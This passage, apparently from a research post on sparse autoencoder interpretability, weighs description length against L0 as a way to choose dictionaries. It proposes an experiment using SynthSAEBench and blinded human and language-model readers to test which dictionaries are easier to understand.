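The test is weaker evidence against the idea that the true concepts give the shortest description when width is free to vary. An SAE with 4,096 latents has to leave out at least three-quarters of the concepts. A dictionary of all 16,384 true directions would need about 586 bits to encode 34 active concepts as an unordered set, compared with 518 for the narrower SAE. Under the Gaussian formula, a drop in error of at least 12% would offset those 68 extra bits. The true dictionary leaves only rounding error, so it should give a much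 shorter code when the error is counted, at least before adding the bits for the dictionary itself, though training might not find it.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would compare dictionaries with equal error but different description lengths to see which are easier to understand. *SynthSAEBench* is a good place to start because it supplies the true concepts. One would train SAEs of several designs at several widths and values of L0, with repeated runs, and group those with the same error on new data. For each SAE, one would measure the entropy of its rounded code, the bits needed to encode its dictionary, and how well its latents match the concepts.

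Comparisons are most informative when L0 and bits disagree, but such cases may be hard to find among ordinary SAEs. In the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 activations, L0 fell so quickly with width that the wider dictionary did better on both measures throughout the range calculated earlier. The experiment should therefore include very wide dictionaries, small training sets and designs that differ in how their latents overlap. One could also create disagreements, for example by splitting latents into duplicates, which adds bits but leaves L0 unchanged.

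To add anything to L0, description length should predict how well latents match the concepts among SAEs with the same error and the same L0. Tests should also vary the correlations and hierarchies in the data, because the calculations suggest that short codes recover independent concepts but merge related ones.

In the second stage, a language model and human readers would see descriptions of single latents, without knowing which SAE the latents came from, and predict where and how strongly each one fires. The sample should include common and dominant latents in proportion to their use, because an average over all latents can hide a few bad ones. Readers should also explain whole activations from several active latents. Only this task would test independent additivity, the assumption behind separate coding.

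The tolerance would also need some justification. A practical method from *Structuring Sparsity* is to round the activations more and more coarsely until performance on a task drops. In DINOv3, preserving 80% of the variance left image classification almost unaffected, but depth estimation required about 90%. Repeating the comparison at both levels would show whether the preferred dictionary depends on the task.

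An easier first step would be to compute description lengths for the SAEs already trained and scored in the Gemma audit, then repeat the analysis within groups of similar error and L0.
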